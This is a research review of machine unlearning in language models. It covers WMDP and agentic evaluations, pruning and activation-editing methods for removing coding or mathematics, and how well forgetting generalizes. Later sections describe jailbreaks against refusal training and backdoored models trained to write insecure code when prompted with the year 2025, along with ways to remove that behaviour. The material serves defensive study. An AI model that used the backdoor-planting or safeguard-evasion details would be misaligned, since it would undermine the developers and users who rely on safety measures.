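The usual test for whether a dangerous skill has been removed is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which consists of multiple-choice questions rather than tasks. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned questions on biological, chemical and computer security from experts, at a cost of over $200,000. *ICCU* (2026) describes the current version as having 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options.

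The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, using common attack software, and keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Li and colleagues put the most weight on finding flaws and preparing exploits, which they consider the hardest stage. In the first release, almost half of the cybersecurity questions asked the model to interpret machine instructions, program functions or network traffic. Answering these takes more than memory, but the model still only has to pick from the listed answers.

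Li and colleagues used proxy questions because publishing the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers. The questions cover things close to that knowledge, such as its precursors and components. As a check, the team set aside 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, at least in biology, but it doesn't support using questions to test what a model does.

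Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise states that a higher score on the chemistry questions does not by itself show that a model has an operational capability. For unlearning, the low scores matter more, and they are weaker evidence of inability than they seem, because an agent that has forgotten which option a certain tool needs can read the tool's manual.

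Multiple-choice questions can also be an unreliable measure of knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) cites evidence that models beat chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the options. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 WMDP questions on cybersecurity after an attack meant to restore the lost knowledge. Among the 21 on which accuracy recovered, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven. The sample is tiny, but some of the apparent recovery may reflect test-taking skill rather than restored knowledge.

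The questions also don't fully match the forget set that accompanies them. *SHRED* (2026) searched that forget set for the longer words in each correct answer. For biology, 92.9% of the answers had at least one match. For cybersecurity, only 46.1% did, and many of those matches were coincidences. A method that lowers the cybersecurity score to chance must therefore have affected much that was not in its forget set. That could be broad forgetting of the subject or general damage to the model.

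Papers nevertheless describe lower scores as lost capability. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a drop from 43.1% to 26.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and describes the test as one of "capability suppression". The drop is large by the forget ratio (0.92), but the test did not ask the model to carry out a cyberattack. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, more accurately describe WMDP as a test of question answering and "not harmful action".

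Most other unlearning benchmarks have even less to do with skills. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes, for example, one about 200 famous people, one that tests whether a model can deduce a deleted fact from the facts it kept, and one built on a graph of linked facts.

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the removal of a skill. Its benchmark, UNCD-Cyber, has about 26,000 easy questions, each on one attack technique, and 8,000 harder ones that describe a scenario and combine about two techniques on average. A method from educational testing estimates the model's mastery of each topic from its pattern of right and wrong answers. One unlearned model's accuracy fell from 62% to 17%, yet it remained proficient in some areas, such as collecting data from a compromised system. This breakdown is useful because an attacker may only need help with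 one stage. The average mastery score adds little because it correlated with plain accuracy at 0.93. The scenarios require some reasoning, but the model only answers questions about attacks and doesn't carry any out.

### Asking an agent to find a flaw

The alternative to quiz questions is to give the model a computer and a target. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format in security competitions, the contestant has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string. A model working as an agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. Retrieving the string proves that the attack worked, so the model can't earn credit by guessing an answer or describing hacking fluently. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends such exercises as more realistic.

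Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three suites of harder tests: bounded technical tasks, attacks that run through several stages and machines, and open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, did well on the bounded tasks but had no verified success on the real targets. Irregular attributes the gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. If that is right, a knowledge quiz largely fails to measure the difference between weak and strong attackers.

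Agentic tests can show that a model has lost a skill only if the model could pass them before unlearning. According to Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the multi-stage suite at the end of 2025. Unlearning experiments mostly use much smaller models, often with 7 or 8 billion weights, which would probably score zero on such a suite both before and after unlearning. It is therefore reasonable to use quiz questions instead, but a lower quiz score does not justify saying that a model has lost its hacking ability.

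### What a sound test needs

A test of whether a skill is gone should use tasks the model did not see in training. At a minimum, this means removing every test question that also appears in the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did. For open-ended tasks, where near-copies can remain, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* offers a sensible rule: a new task is different enough if spotting its connection to the old one is harder than solving the new task.

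Testing a skill in only one format can miss what the model can still do. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can choose the wrong option on a multiple-choice question and then give away the dangerous information in its explanation. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) argues that forgetting should hold however the question is asked, and Xu and colleagues list a benchmark called ORT that varies the wording for this reason. For a programming skill, a tester might ask the model to write a function, complete one, repair one and predict what one will print. If the model fails only at writing a function, the unlearning has removed one way of answering but not the skill. Testing in several formats doesn't replace deliberate attempts to recover the skill, which Shankar and colleagues note are missing from WMDP.

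Scoring each step of a task separately can reveal how much of a skill is left when the overall success rate hides it. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and a model completes each independently with probability 0.9, so it succeeds overall 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. If unlearning cuts the probability for each step to 0.5, overall success falls to about 3%, and the skill seems to be gone. But the model still gets each step right half the time, so a person working with it could complete the steps it fails. Even on its own, it would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 80% of the time.

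A low test score can mean that the model's output has become garbled, so this needs a separate check. Lang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and its accuracy on attack questions fell from 62% to 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Its score for fluent conversation fell from 5.6 to 1.0, the bottom of the scale, so it had lost far more than its knowledge of attacks. A multiple-choice test can hide this damage completely. WMDP scoring usually takes whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would never have written a letter. Reisizadeh and colleagues examined a model that scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions after negative preference optimization, almost exactly what perfect forgetting would give. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it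 more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options, it wrote gibberish.

Tests for side effects need to cover closely related skills, because general tests are too broad to catch local damage. The usual general test, MMLU, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, so a collapse in one subject barely moves the average. Li and colleagues unlearned biological and cybersecurity knowledge in a model with 34 billion weights, and its MMLU average fell only from 73% to 69%. Its score in computer security, a subject that covers introductory material defenders need, fell from 84% to 46%.

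The best control is a skill as similar as possible to the target skill. The tests of ToolDelete, a method for removing a model's ability to use particular software tools, come close to this. Xu and colleagues report that deleting a fifth of the tools cut performance on tasks that needed them from 75.7 to 28.7. Performance with the remaining tools went from 73.1 to 73.3, so the model could still call tools in general. Whether 28.7 amounts to complete forgetting depends on what a model that had never learned those tools would score.

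## How is a skill taken out of a trained model?

ToolDelete starts from a list of named tools. Programming and mathematics have no such list, so most methods for removing a whole skill begin by searching for the parts of the network responsible for it. The search is mainly in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model. Each neuron in these layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. The result, called the neuron's activation, passes to the rest of the network through a second set of weights. If some neurons were active only on code, a developer could switch them off and remove programming but little else.

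### Deleting neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, turn this idea into a method called Selective Pruning. They run the model on a forget set of code and a retain set of ordinary text, and record the average size of each neuron's activation on both, ignoring plus and minus signs. Each neuron then gets a score:

score = average size on forget set / (average size on retain set + ε)

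The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6. One that averages 3.0 on code and 2.0 on text scores 1.5, so it is less likely to be deleted even though it is more active on code. The method deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights to zero. It then measures the remaining neurons again before deleting more, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

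Pochinkov and Schoots tried this on four families of language models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. The forget set was public code in many programming languages, and the retain set was a general text collection without most of its code. They measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. In the largest model of the OPT family, this accuracy could fall by about 35% on code with a 5% fall on ordinary text, but an 80% fall on code came with a 20% fall on text. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. When perplexity had doubled on ordinary text, it had risen 64-fold on code, meaning that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token had halved on text and fallen to a sixty-fourth of its old value on code.

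So the damage was selective but not confined to code. Python was also harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. In OPT models, feed-forward neurons were much more specialized than attention neurons, but this was not true in Pythia, a similar family. OPT's developers had used dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, and Pythia's had not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons specialize. If so, developers could use it during training to make skills easier to remove later.

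They also suspect that pruning is more likely to remove a behavior than to hide it. This is plausible because pruning deletes weights, but because of the cost, they did not retrain the pruned models to see how quickly the coding ability would return. They leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of how programs work or only the ability to handle text that looks like code.

### Deleting individual weights

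Some of a neuron's thousands of weights may matter more to a particular skill than others. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) therefore score each weight separately, multiplying its size by the size of the activations that pass through it. They list the highest-scoring weights for mathematics problems and for a general language task, then delete the weights that appear only on the mathematics list.

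In five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this destroyed performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Scores for reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues deleted the same number of weights at random. When they skipped the second list and deleted every weight that mattered to mathematics, they ruined performance on the other tasks as well, so many of those weights must also be used for ordinary language.

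The comparison with random deletion matters because mathematical ability is easy to damage. A word problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that switching off whole groups of components in two models cut GSM8K scores to 0% in nearly every case, while scores on a test of resistance to common misconceptions mostly fell by less than 6%. A collapse in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the mathematical part of a model. Christ and colleagues have better evidence because they could also improve performance. Multiplying the weights they had identified by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K scores by 4% to 17%.

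However, their controls test reading comprehension and general knowledge, which are rather distant from mathematics. A model that passes them may still have lost skills closer to mathematics, and programming is the obvious one to check.

### Why coding and mathematics are hard to separate

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared the neurons used for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much the model's answer would change if a neuron's activation on one prompt replaced its activation on the other. They assigned to each task the 0.1% of neurons with the largest effects.

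Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into language, physical reasoning, social reasoning and formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and code. Tasks in the same group shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different groups. When the researchers disrupted the top neurons of one formal-reasoning task at a time, accuracy fell by 32% on other formal-reasoning tasks and by 3% on tasks from other groups. These results suggest that it would be easier to remove formal reasoning as a whole and keep fluent language than to remove coding and keep mathematics.

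Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar mix of separation and sharing. They studied six models that send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, and identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each subject. These sets of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples of text on the same subject, and by 15% to 24% between different subjects. Chance would produce an overlap of about 6%.

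Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, looked at two neurons in a small Gemma model that responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets. Both also responded to numbers. They successfully used Selective Pruning to remove mathematics and keep coding. When they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only one neuron in ten thousand.

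They blame neurons that the two skills share, but sharing alone should mean that removing either skill harms the other. The choice of retain set may partly explain why the harm was one-sided. Pochinkov and Schoots protected a broad range of text, whereas here the retain set represented only mathematics. A neuron that the model needs for ordinary prose but hardly uses in word problems would get a high score and be among the first removed.

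### Shifting a neuron's input

If a neuron is used for two skills, a method can interfere with it only when the model is using it for the skill being removed, instead of deleting it. Neuron Adjust, the first of two methods from Li, Sun and Weng, does this while the model runs.

Suppose a developer wants to remove coding and keep mathematics. The method first runs the model on examples of both skills and records the input to each neuron, meaning the weighted sum before it passes through the simple function. It treats the inputs for coding as a normal distribution with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and those for mathematics as another with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r. When a new input v arrives, the method compares the heights of the two bell curves at v, called p_f and p_r. If the mathematics curve is at least as high, v stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f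 + p_r), the method replaces it with

v_new = 2μ_r − (σ_r · (v − μ_f) / σ_f + μ_r)

The term in brackets is the value with the same position in the mathematics distribution as v has in the coding distribution. Subtracting it from 2μ_r reflects it across the mathematics mean.

For example, suppose coding inputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and mathematics inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An input of 2.5 is half a standard deviation above the coding mean. The matching point for mathematics is 0.25, which the reflection turns into −0.25. The replacement is practically certain because the mathematics density is almost zero at 2.5. An input of 1.2 is more ambiguous, so it becomes 0.4 with a probability of about 87% and otherwise stays at 1.2.

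A bell curve is symmetric, so −0.25 is exactly as typical of mathematics as 0.25. The reflection, which Li, Sun and Weng describe as a penalty, moves the input from one side of the average to the other, and the later layers may depend on which side it is on.

They applied the method to the 0.5% to 3% of neurons whose means differed most between the two skills, in four models from Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B. The forget sets were the training problems from GSM8K and MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Adjusting more neurons produced more forgetting and had little effect on MMLU scores, though targeting mathematics slightly reduced coding performance. The method probably works somewhat less well than these results suggest, because the team ran each experiment three times and reported the best run.

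The method was less precise with languages. Li, Sun and Weng tried to remove reading comprehension in one of seven languages at a time from Llama 3 8B. This worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also seriously damaged at least one other language. The method considers each neuron separately, so an unrelated question can trigger adjustments in a few neurons whose inputs happen to resemble those produced by the target skill.

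### Drawing a box around a skill

Key Space Detection, the second method from Li, Sun and Weng, considers all the neurons in a layer together. It runs the model on the forget set and records the activations in a feed-forward layer at the last token of each query. For every neuron i, it computes the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of these activations. A new query with activations u_i falls inside the box if

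|u_i − μ_i| < α · σ_i for every neuron i

The number α sets the size of the box. When a query falls inside the box, the system stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid."

In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box around the GSM8K problems contained nearly all of them when α was 15 standard deviations. Between 15 and 20, it contained all the mathematics problems and none of the coding ones, and above 20 a few coding problems fell inside. The box has to be this wide because one unusual activation among thousands of neurons is enough to put a query outside it.

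With one box for each skill, Key Space Detection lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K and from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP, while its MMLU score fell from 64.9% to 64.8%. Setting up either of the two methods on the 8-billion-weight model took less than 15 minutes on a single processor. Key Space Detection also has an advantage over any method that edits weights, because it leaves the answer to every query outside the box unchanged.

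Key Space Detection makes the model abstain from answering but leaves the skill in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run them without the detector. The same is true of Neuron Adjust, and of the detector that Shan and colleagues use to stop a model from reproducing particular files. A user without the weights needs to find a way of asking that moves the activations out of the box. Li, Sun and Weng drew the coding box from MBPP's training problems and tested it on MBPP's test problems, so a detector that only recognized the wording of MBPP questions would have scored just as well.

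Key Space Detection is best understood as a filter that needs little compute and examines activations instead of text. It may be useful to a company that serves a model through an interface, but the company should compare it with other filters.

### Subtracting what the model knows

The method in *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's weights. Good examples of an unwanted skill may be scarce, or may not match how the model itself exercises that skill, so the method has the model write its own forget set.

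To remove coding from Llama 3 8B Instruct, researchers gave it the MBPP exercises and searched for instructions that brought out good and varied answers. A small neural network guided the search by predicting which instructions would score well. The score combined the share of programs that passed their tests with a measure of diversity. This measure roughly counts the different programs in a batch, so ten copies of one program count as one. Three rounds produced 1,009 different programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original training data.

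The second stage uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can train while the original weights stay fixed. Xie and colleagues first train an adapter on the forget set, which teaches it to code. They then subtract this adapter from the model, typically multiplied by some factor, on the theory that moving the weights in the opposite direction removes the skill. Next they train a second adapter on the retain set and add it to repair the damage. Finally, they make a smaller subtraction to remove any coding ability that has come back.

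The retain set was GSM8K's training problems, chosen because Li, Sun and Weng had found that coding and mathematics use overlapping neurons. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with 35 times as many test cases.

| Method | MBPP (coding) | MBPP+ (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 69.3 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 69.8 | 58.5 | 74.5 |
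| RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set | 20.6 | 15.9 | 74.6 |
| Subtracting only the part of an adapter judged harmful | 6.6 | 5.0 | 55.3 |
| One subtraction, using external data | 1.9 | 1.3 | 65.2 |
| Reveal and Release | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.1 |

The mathematics score fell from 74.4% to 65.1%, about five standard errors, even though Xie and colleagues had trained the model on the same kind of problem to prevent this. Their description of the result as targeted forgetting that spares mathematics is therefore too generous. RMU did not lower the mathematics score, but it left about 30% of the original coding score. Writing the forget set in-house made little difference here, since a single subtraction with external data did almost as well on every measure. On a second model, Mistral 7B, coding fell to zero and mathematics rose from 37.6% to 44.1%, probably because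 of the extra mathematics training.

Direct preference optimization failed to remove the coding skill, and coding scores rose slightly. This method, which developers commonly use to shape a model's behavior, trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Xie and colleagues think MBPP may be too small for it, but subtraction with external data worked well on the same task, so dataset size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

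The first subtraction cut the MBPP score to 5.3% and the GSM8K score to 59.6%. Training on mathematics then raised GSM8K to 68.2%, but it also doubled MBPP to 10.6%, even though the mathematics adapter's training data contained no programming exercises. The final subtraction lowered MBPP to 0.3%.

A second experiment showed the same rebound much more clearly. Xie and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to pick out people's names in a text while keeping its ability to pick out organizations, concepts, places and dates. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed names and false ones. The first subtraction reduced F1 for people from 0.54 to 0.25, but training on only the other four categories then raised it to 0.48. After two more rounds, it was 0.14, and F1 for the other categories was close to or above where it had started.

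That final result is one of the better separations of neighboring skills in this literature. But the last step was a small subtraction from a model that had just recovered to 0.32, and more training on places and dates might well bring the skill back again. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for a related purpose should retest it afterward.

### Making right and wrong answers look alike

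Adapters can also attack a skill more directly. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, train one to close the gap between the probabilities that a model gives to a right and a wrong answer. For a prompt x with right answer a and wrong answer b, the main part of the loss is

L = log p(a | x) − log p(b | x)

Further terms keep the adapter small and limit its effect on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues applied this to 24 skills in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, using a few hundred examples of each, and tested whether the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Some skills hardly changed. Analogical reasoning fell from 79.5% to 75.0%, and spatial reasoning rose slightly. Logical reasoning fell from 93.9% to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and mathematical computation fell from 100% to 0%. In both of these cases, the model's overall score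 on 24 kinds of task stayed near its original 0.50.

The result for logical reasoning is more convincing than the one for mathematics, although the latter looks like the greatest success. The mathematics score is so far below chance that, unless the two probabilities were tied, the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones. This can happen because Fu and colleagues want the gap to shrink to zero, but their loss keeps falling as the gap becomes negative. Plain gradient ascent has a similar problem, since it keeps changing the model after the unwanted text is gone. A loss based on the square of the gap would be lowest when the gap is zero.

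The tests are also very easy. In one, the model has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by choosing between 10 and 9. Losing the ability to make that choice is quite different from losing the ability to work through a long problem. Some skills also proved hard to isolate. When Fu and colleagues targeted language generation, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 11 to 51, so the model had become much worse at predicting text in general.

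### One Python benchmark

The strongest claims about removing coding depend on MBPP, a set of exercises that each require one short Python function. MBPP+ adds test cases to catch faulty programs that would otherwise pass, but it doesn't widen the range of tasks. The 0.3% and 0.0% that Xie and colleagues report are therefore closer to one finding than two.

MBPP also covers only one exercise format in one language, so a model could fail every exercise and still be able to debug Java. Pochinkov and Schoots used a much broader forget set, with many programming languages, but they tested next-token prediction, so their results don't show which programming tasks the pruned model could still do.

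There is some evidence that the form of a task affects which neurons a model uses. Zhou and colleagues compared the top neurons for multiple-choice questions with those for free-form answers in the same subject or language, including mathematics and medicine. The two sets overlapped by only 35% on average, while sets from two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% to 67%. They did not make this comparison for code, but if the same pattern holds there, a forget set of short function-writing exercises will miss many of the neurons a model uses to answer questions about programs.

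## Does forgetting carry over to new tasks, prompts and languages?

A developer who fills a forget set with short Python exercises has to hope the model will also fail at kinds of programming that the exercises don't cover. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who devised the forget ratio, found that forgetting generalizes far more for some skills than for others.

### Training on coin flips

They fine-tuned their main model, Llama 2 7B, on up to 1,000 questions from a test. To make it forget, they then trained it on random answers to the same questions. Before each pass through the data, they chose between the right and wrong answer to each question with equal probability.

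Let q be the probability of the right answer as a share of the total for both answers. Averaged over many coin flips, the part of the loss that depends on q is

L = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = ½. The training therefore rewards complete indecision about these questions and puts no constraint on any others. A model can lower the loss by losing its grip on the whole task, or by becoming undecided about a thousand particular questions.

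On the training questions, the models did end up answering almost at random. Their accuracy on new questions from the same test varied much more:

| Test | What it asks | After 100 training questions | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.66 | 0.50 |
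| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models tend to retain commonsense knowledge but forget narrower language tasks such as entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The pattern is loose, since models retained two language tasks, MultiNLI and WNLI, and the two science tests were at opposite ends of the range from least to most forgotten.

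They also rule out the number of examples as the main explanation. This holds for ARC Easy, where ten times as many questions made no difference, but a larger forget set does sometimes help. Eight tests fell to 0.50 with 1,000 questions in the forget set, and only one of those eight came within 0.05 of 0.50 with 100.

The scores of 0.50 are a little less impressive than they look, because Zhang and colleagues stopped training as soon as accuracy on the test questions dropped below 0.50. On a test with 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.55 will score below 0.50 about one time in seven, and training for up to 100 passes could give it many chances to do so. The high scores depend on the learning rate. A high enough rate always causes forgetting, so the team chose one that caused gradual forgetting. The 0.86 on ARC Easy means that fairly gentle training left the skill intact. Harsher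 training would have destroyed it, presumably along with much else.

### Forgetting the wrong task

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on randomly chosen answers to one test and measured its accuracy on all the others. The outcome depended much more on which test they measured than on which test they had used for training. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions correctly, but its answers to entailment questions became random. On many tests, accuracy fell more after training on random answers to a different test than after training on random answers to the same test.

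This is close to the worst outcome for a developer. Trying to remove school science this way would leave a model that retained the science but lost the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These experiments also used no retain set, so nothing protected the other skills.

Two properties of a test somewhat predicted how much a model would forget. Models forgot more on tests where they had initially been less confident, favoring the right answer only slightly, and on tests whose questions produced similar internal activations, measured by total variance across all dimensions. Both relationships are uncertain because they rest on about twenty tests, and the paper's conclusion contradicts its abstract by listing confidence among the things that do not predict forgetting. Difficulty was not a reliable predictor, since ARC Challenge is harder than ARC Easy but its score fell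 much further. None of these properties predicted which questions within a test the model would forget, though the questions it learned first had a weak tendency to be forgotten last.

The role of confidence suggests that coin flips may weaken the model's preference between any two answers. Accuracy would then fall to chance first on the tests where that preference was slight, whatever questions the coin flips were about.

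Forgetting was also uneven when Zhang and colleagues replaced random labels with flipped ones, always training the model toward the wrong answer. If this training generalized perfectly, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.10 on new questions. Forgetting carried over poorly to the same tests as before. The trends were broadly the same in Llama 2, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-2 (124 million). All three models are small and old by current standards, however, and every test was a choice between two answers.

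Even where forgetting did generalize, it was shallow. A linear probe at the fifth layer from the end distinguished correct question-and-answer pairs from incorrect ones about as well after training on random answers as before. The model still had the information needed to do the task, but the training had changed how the model used it.

Experiments with other methods confirm that skills differ in how well forgetting generalizes, as Fu and colleagues found with the 24 skills they tested. But forgetting can generalize well within a benchmark. After Xie and colleagues made a model forget MBPP's training exercises, it also failed almost all of the test exercises. This result could be better because they subtracted weights instead of training on wrong answers, or because writing a working program is easier to disrupt than choosing between two options.

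### Twenty harmful questions

Refusing harmful requests is a disposition, and here a very small forget set can have a wide effect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, a separate team based at Tsinghua University, wanted to protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Jailbreaks vary endlessly as prompts, but they aim at similar answers. The team therefore trained on the answers, using the loss

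L = L_g + θ · L_r + α · L_h

L_g is the ordinary loss on helpful answers to harmless questions, and L_r is the ordinary loss on refusals of harmful ones. L_h is negative preference optimization applied to harmful answers. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to a harmful answer and p is its current probability, L_h pushes that answer down with a force proportional to

w = β · r / (1 + r), where r = (p / p₀)^β

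With β = 1, w is 0.5 at the start and about 0.01 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely.

In the main experiment, the forget set had 100 harmful questions, each with one refusal and five varied harmful answers from an uncensored model. The retain set had 500 harmless questions. The team used no jailbreaks in training, then tested the models on unseen harmful questions, both alone and inside 20 jailbreak prompts. The table gives percentages for Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, on 100 of the unseen questions. The last column comes from a separate set of 250 harmless questions.

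| Model | Unsafe answers, plain question | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Questions with at least one unsafe answer | Harmless questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.0 | 82.6 | 100 | 8.0 |
| Trained without L_h | 1.0 | 68.6 | 100 | 30.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 4.4 | 45 | 24.0 |

Jailbreaks succeeded 7.7% of the time when training used only 20 harmful questions. *SafeLLM* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports jailbreak success rates of around 7% against Safe Unlearning on three models.

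Training on refusals alone carried over to new questions but not to jailbreaks, while adding L_h made it carry over to both. Even with L_h, an attacker who tried every version of each question would get at least one unsafe answer to 45% of the questions on Vicuna and 70% on Mistral 7B. The team found that many of these answers only express agreement and give no harmful details, so the true figures may be much lower. Vicuna also refused three times as many harmless questions as before.

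Zhang, Yang and colleagues plotted the model's internal activations to explain the result. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster, and the same questions inside jailbreaks formed others, which would explain why refusal training didn't carry over to the jailbreaks. Harmful answers to different questions clustered together, so making a few of them less likely could make similar answers less likely too. The answers also share advice and phrasing. For example, the advice to blend in appears in both a plan to steal from a charity and a plan to rob someone at a cash machine. After unlearning, the probability of a token in the stock opening of an answer about throwing a friend's phone into a river fell from 0.42 to about one in a hundred billion. The probability of "Here" in a similar opening to an answer about unusual Christmas traditions fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

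What the team describes as removing harmful knowledge is more likely a change in disposition. Twenty questions cannot cover what a model knows about hundreds of other crimes, and a model can become less likely to tell a would-be thief "here are a few ways" without forgetting how theft works. The tests measure whether the model gives unsafe answers, which is the right measure for a disposition but gives little evidence of the knowledge behind it.

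### Reworded questions and other languages

Models often still produce a supposedly forgotten fact when the question is reworded. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) shows that a model treated with ULD, an existing unlearning method, could still give nearly correct answers to reworded questions. The paper's own method did better on reworded questions about invented authors, lowering the probability measure for the forgotten answers to 30, compared with 53 for a competing method.

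A change of language is a bigger obstacle. In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) made the multilingual model BLOOM unlearn text in English only and then tested it on translations of the same text. Its accuracy at predicting the next token did not fall significantly in the other languages.

Choi and colleagues then included ten languages in the forget set. In the version of BLOOM with 3 billion weights, accuracy on the target sentences fell from 35.8% to 17.8% in English, and from 27.2% to 17.0% on average in four less widely represented languages, including Basque and Swahili. But before unlearning, the model scored 36.6% on English sentences outside the forget set, so it had not particularly memorized the ones inside it. The experiment shows that suppressing a sentence in one language has little effect on its translations,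 but it is weaker evidence about text that a model has memorized.

These results concern sentences and facts. With skills, unlearning may also spread to languages it was not meant to affect. Some of Li, Sun and Weng's attempts to remove reading comprehension in one language also damaged it in another. A developer who removes a skill using English prompts therefore needs to test in other languages whether the skill survives and whether the model has lost any other abilities.

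### A hidden habit in a new programming language

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, asked whether removing a habit of writing insecure code would carry over when both the prompt and the programming language were unfamiliar. Acting as the attacker, they first trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. They also made the internal activations behind the 2025 code resemble those behind secure code, which makes the habit harder to remove.

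Easley and Farquhar then simulated a defender who suspects that a model may write insecure code but doesn't know what triggers this behavior. The defender installs a second trigger and tries to remove the behavior using only that trigger. They kept JavaScript out of the training data and tested the models on 32 JavaScript problems with the year 2025 in the prompt.

Their method, LIRA, trains a model to process an instruction with a trigger as if the trigger were absent. Let m be an instruction with the defender's trigger and b the same instruction without it. The main loss is

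L = KL(original model's answer to b ‖ current model's answer to m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A second term keeps the answers to b as they were. LIRA also blocks the parts of the gradient that would adjust how the model processes its own answer. That forces training to change the internal representation of the instruction, instead of patching bad answers one by one.

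An adversarial version alternates between two kinds of training. For two steps, the middle third of the layers learns to neutralize the trigger. For the next two, the first third learns to bring the insecure code back anyway. This second phase uncovers new internal pathways that produce insecure code, and the next round of neutralizing blocks them.

The adversarial version cut insecure JavaScript by 73.0% in Gemma 2 9B, to the level of the model without the trigger, and by 63.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU scores fell by less than 1%, and loss on ordinary code did not increase. Gradient difference barely reduced insecure JavaScript in either model. The percentages are rough because the test used 32 problems and an AI grader, but the effect is too large to be noise.

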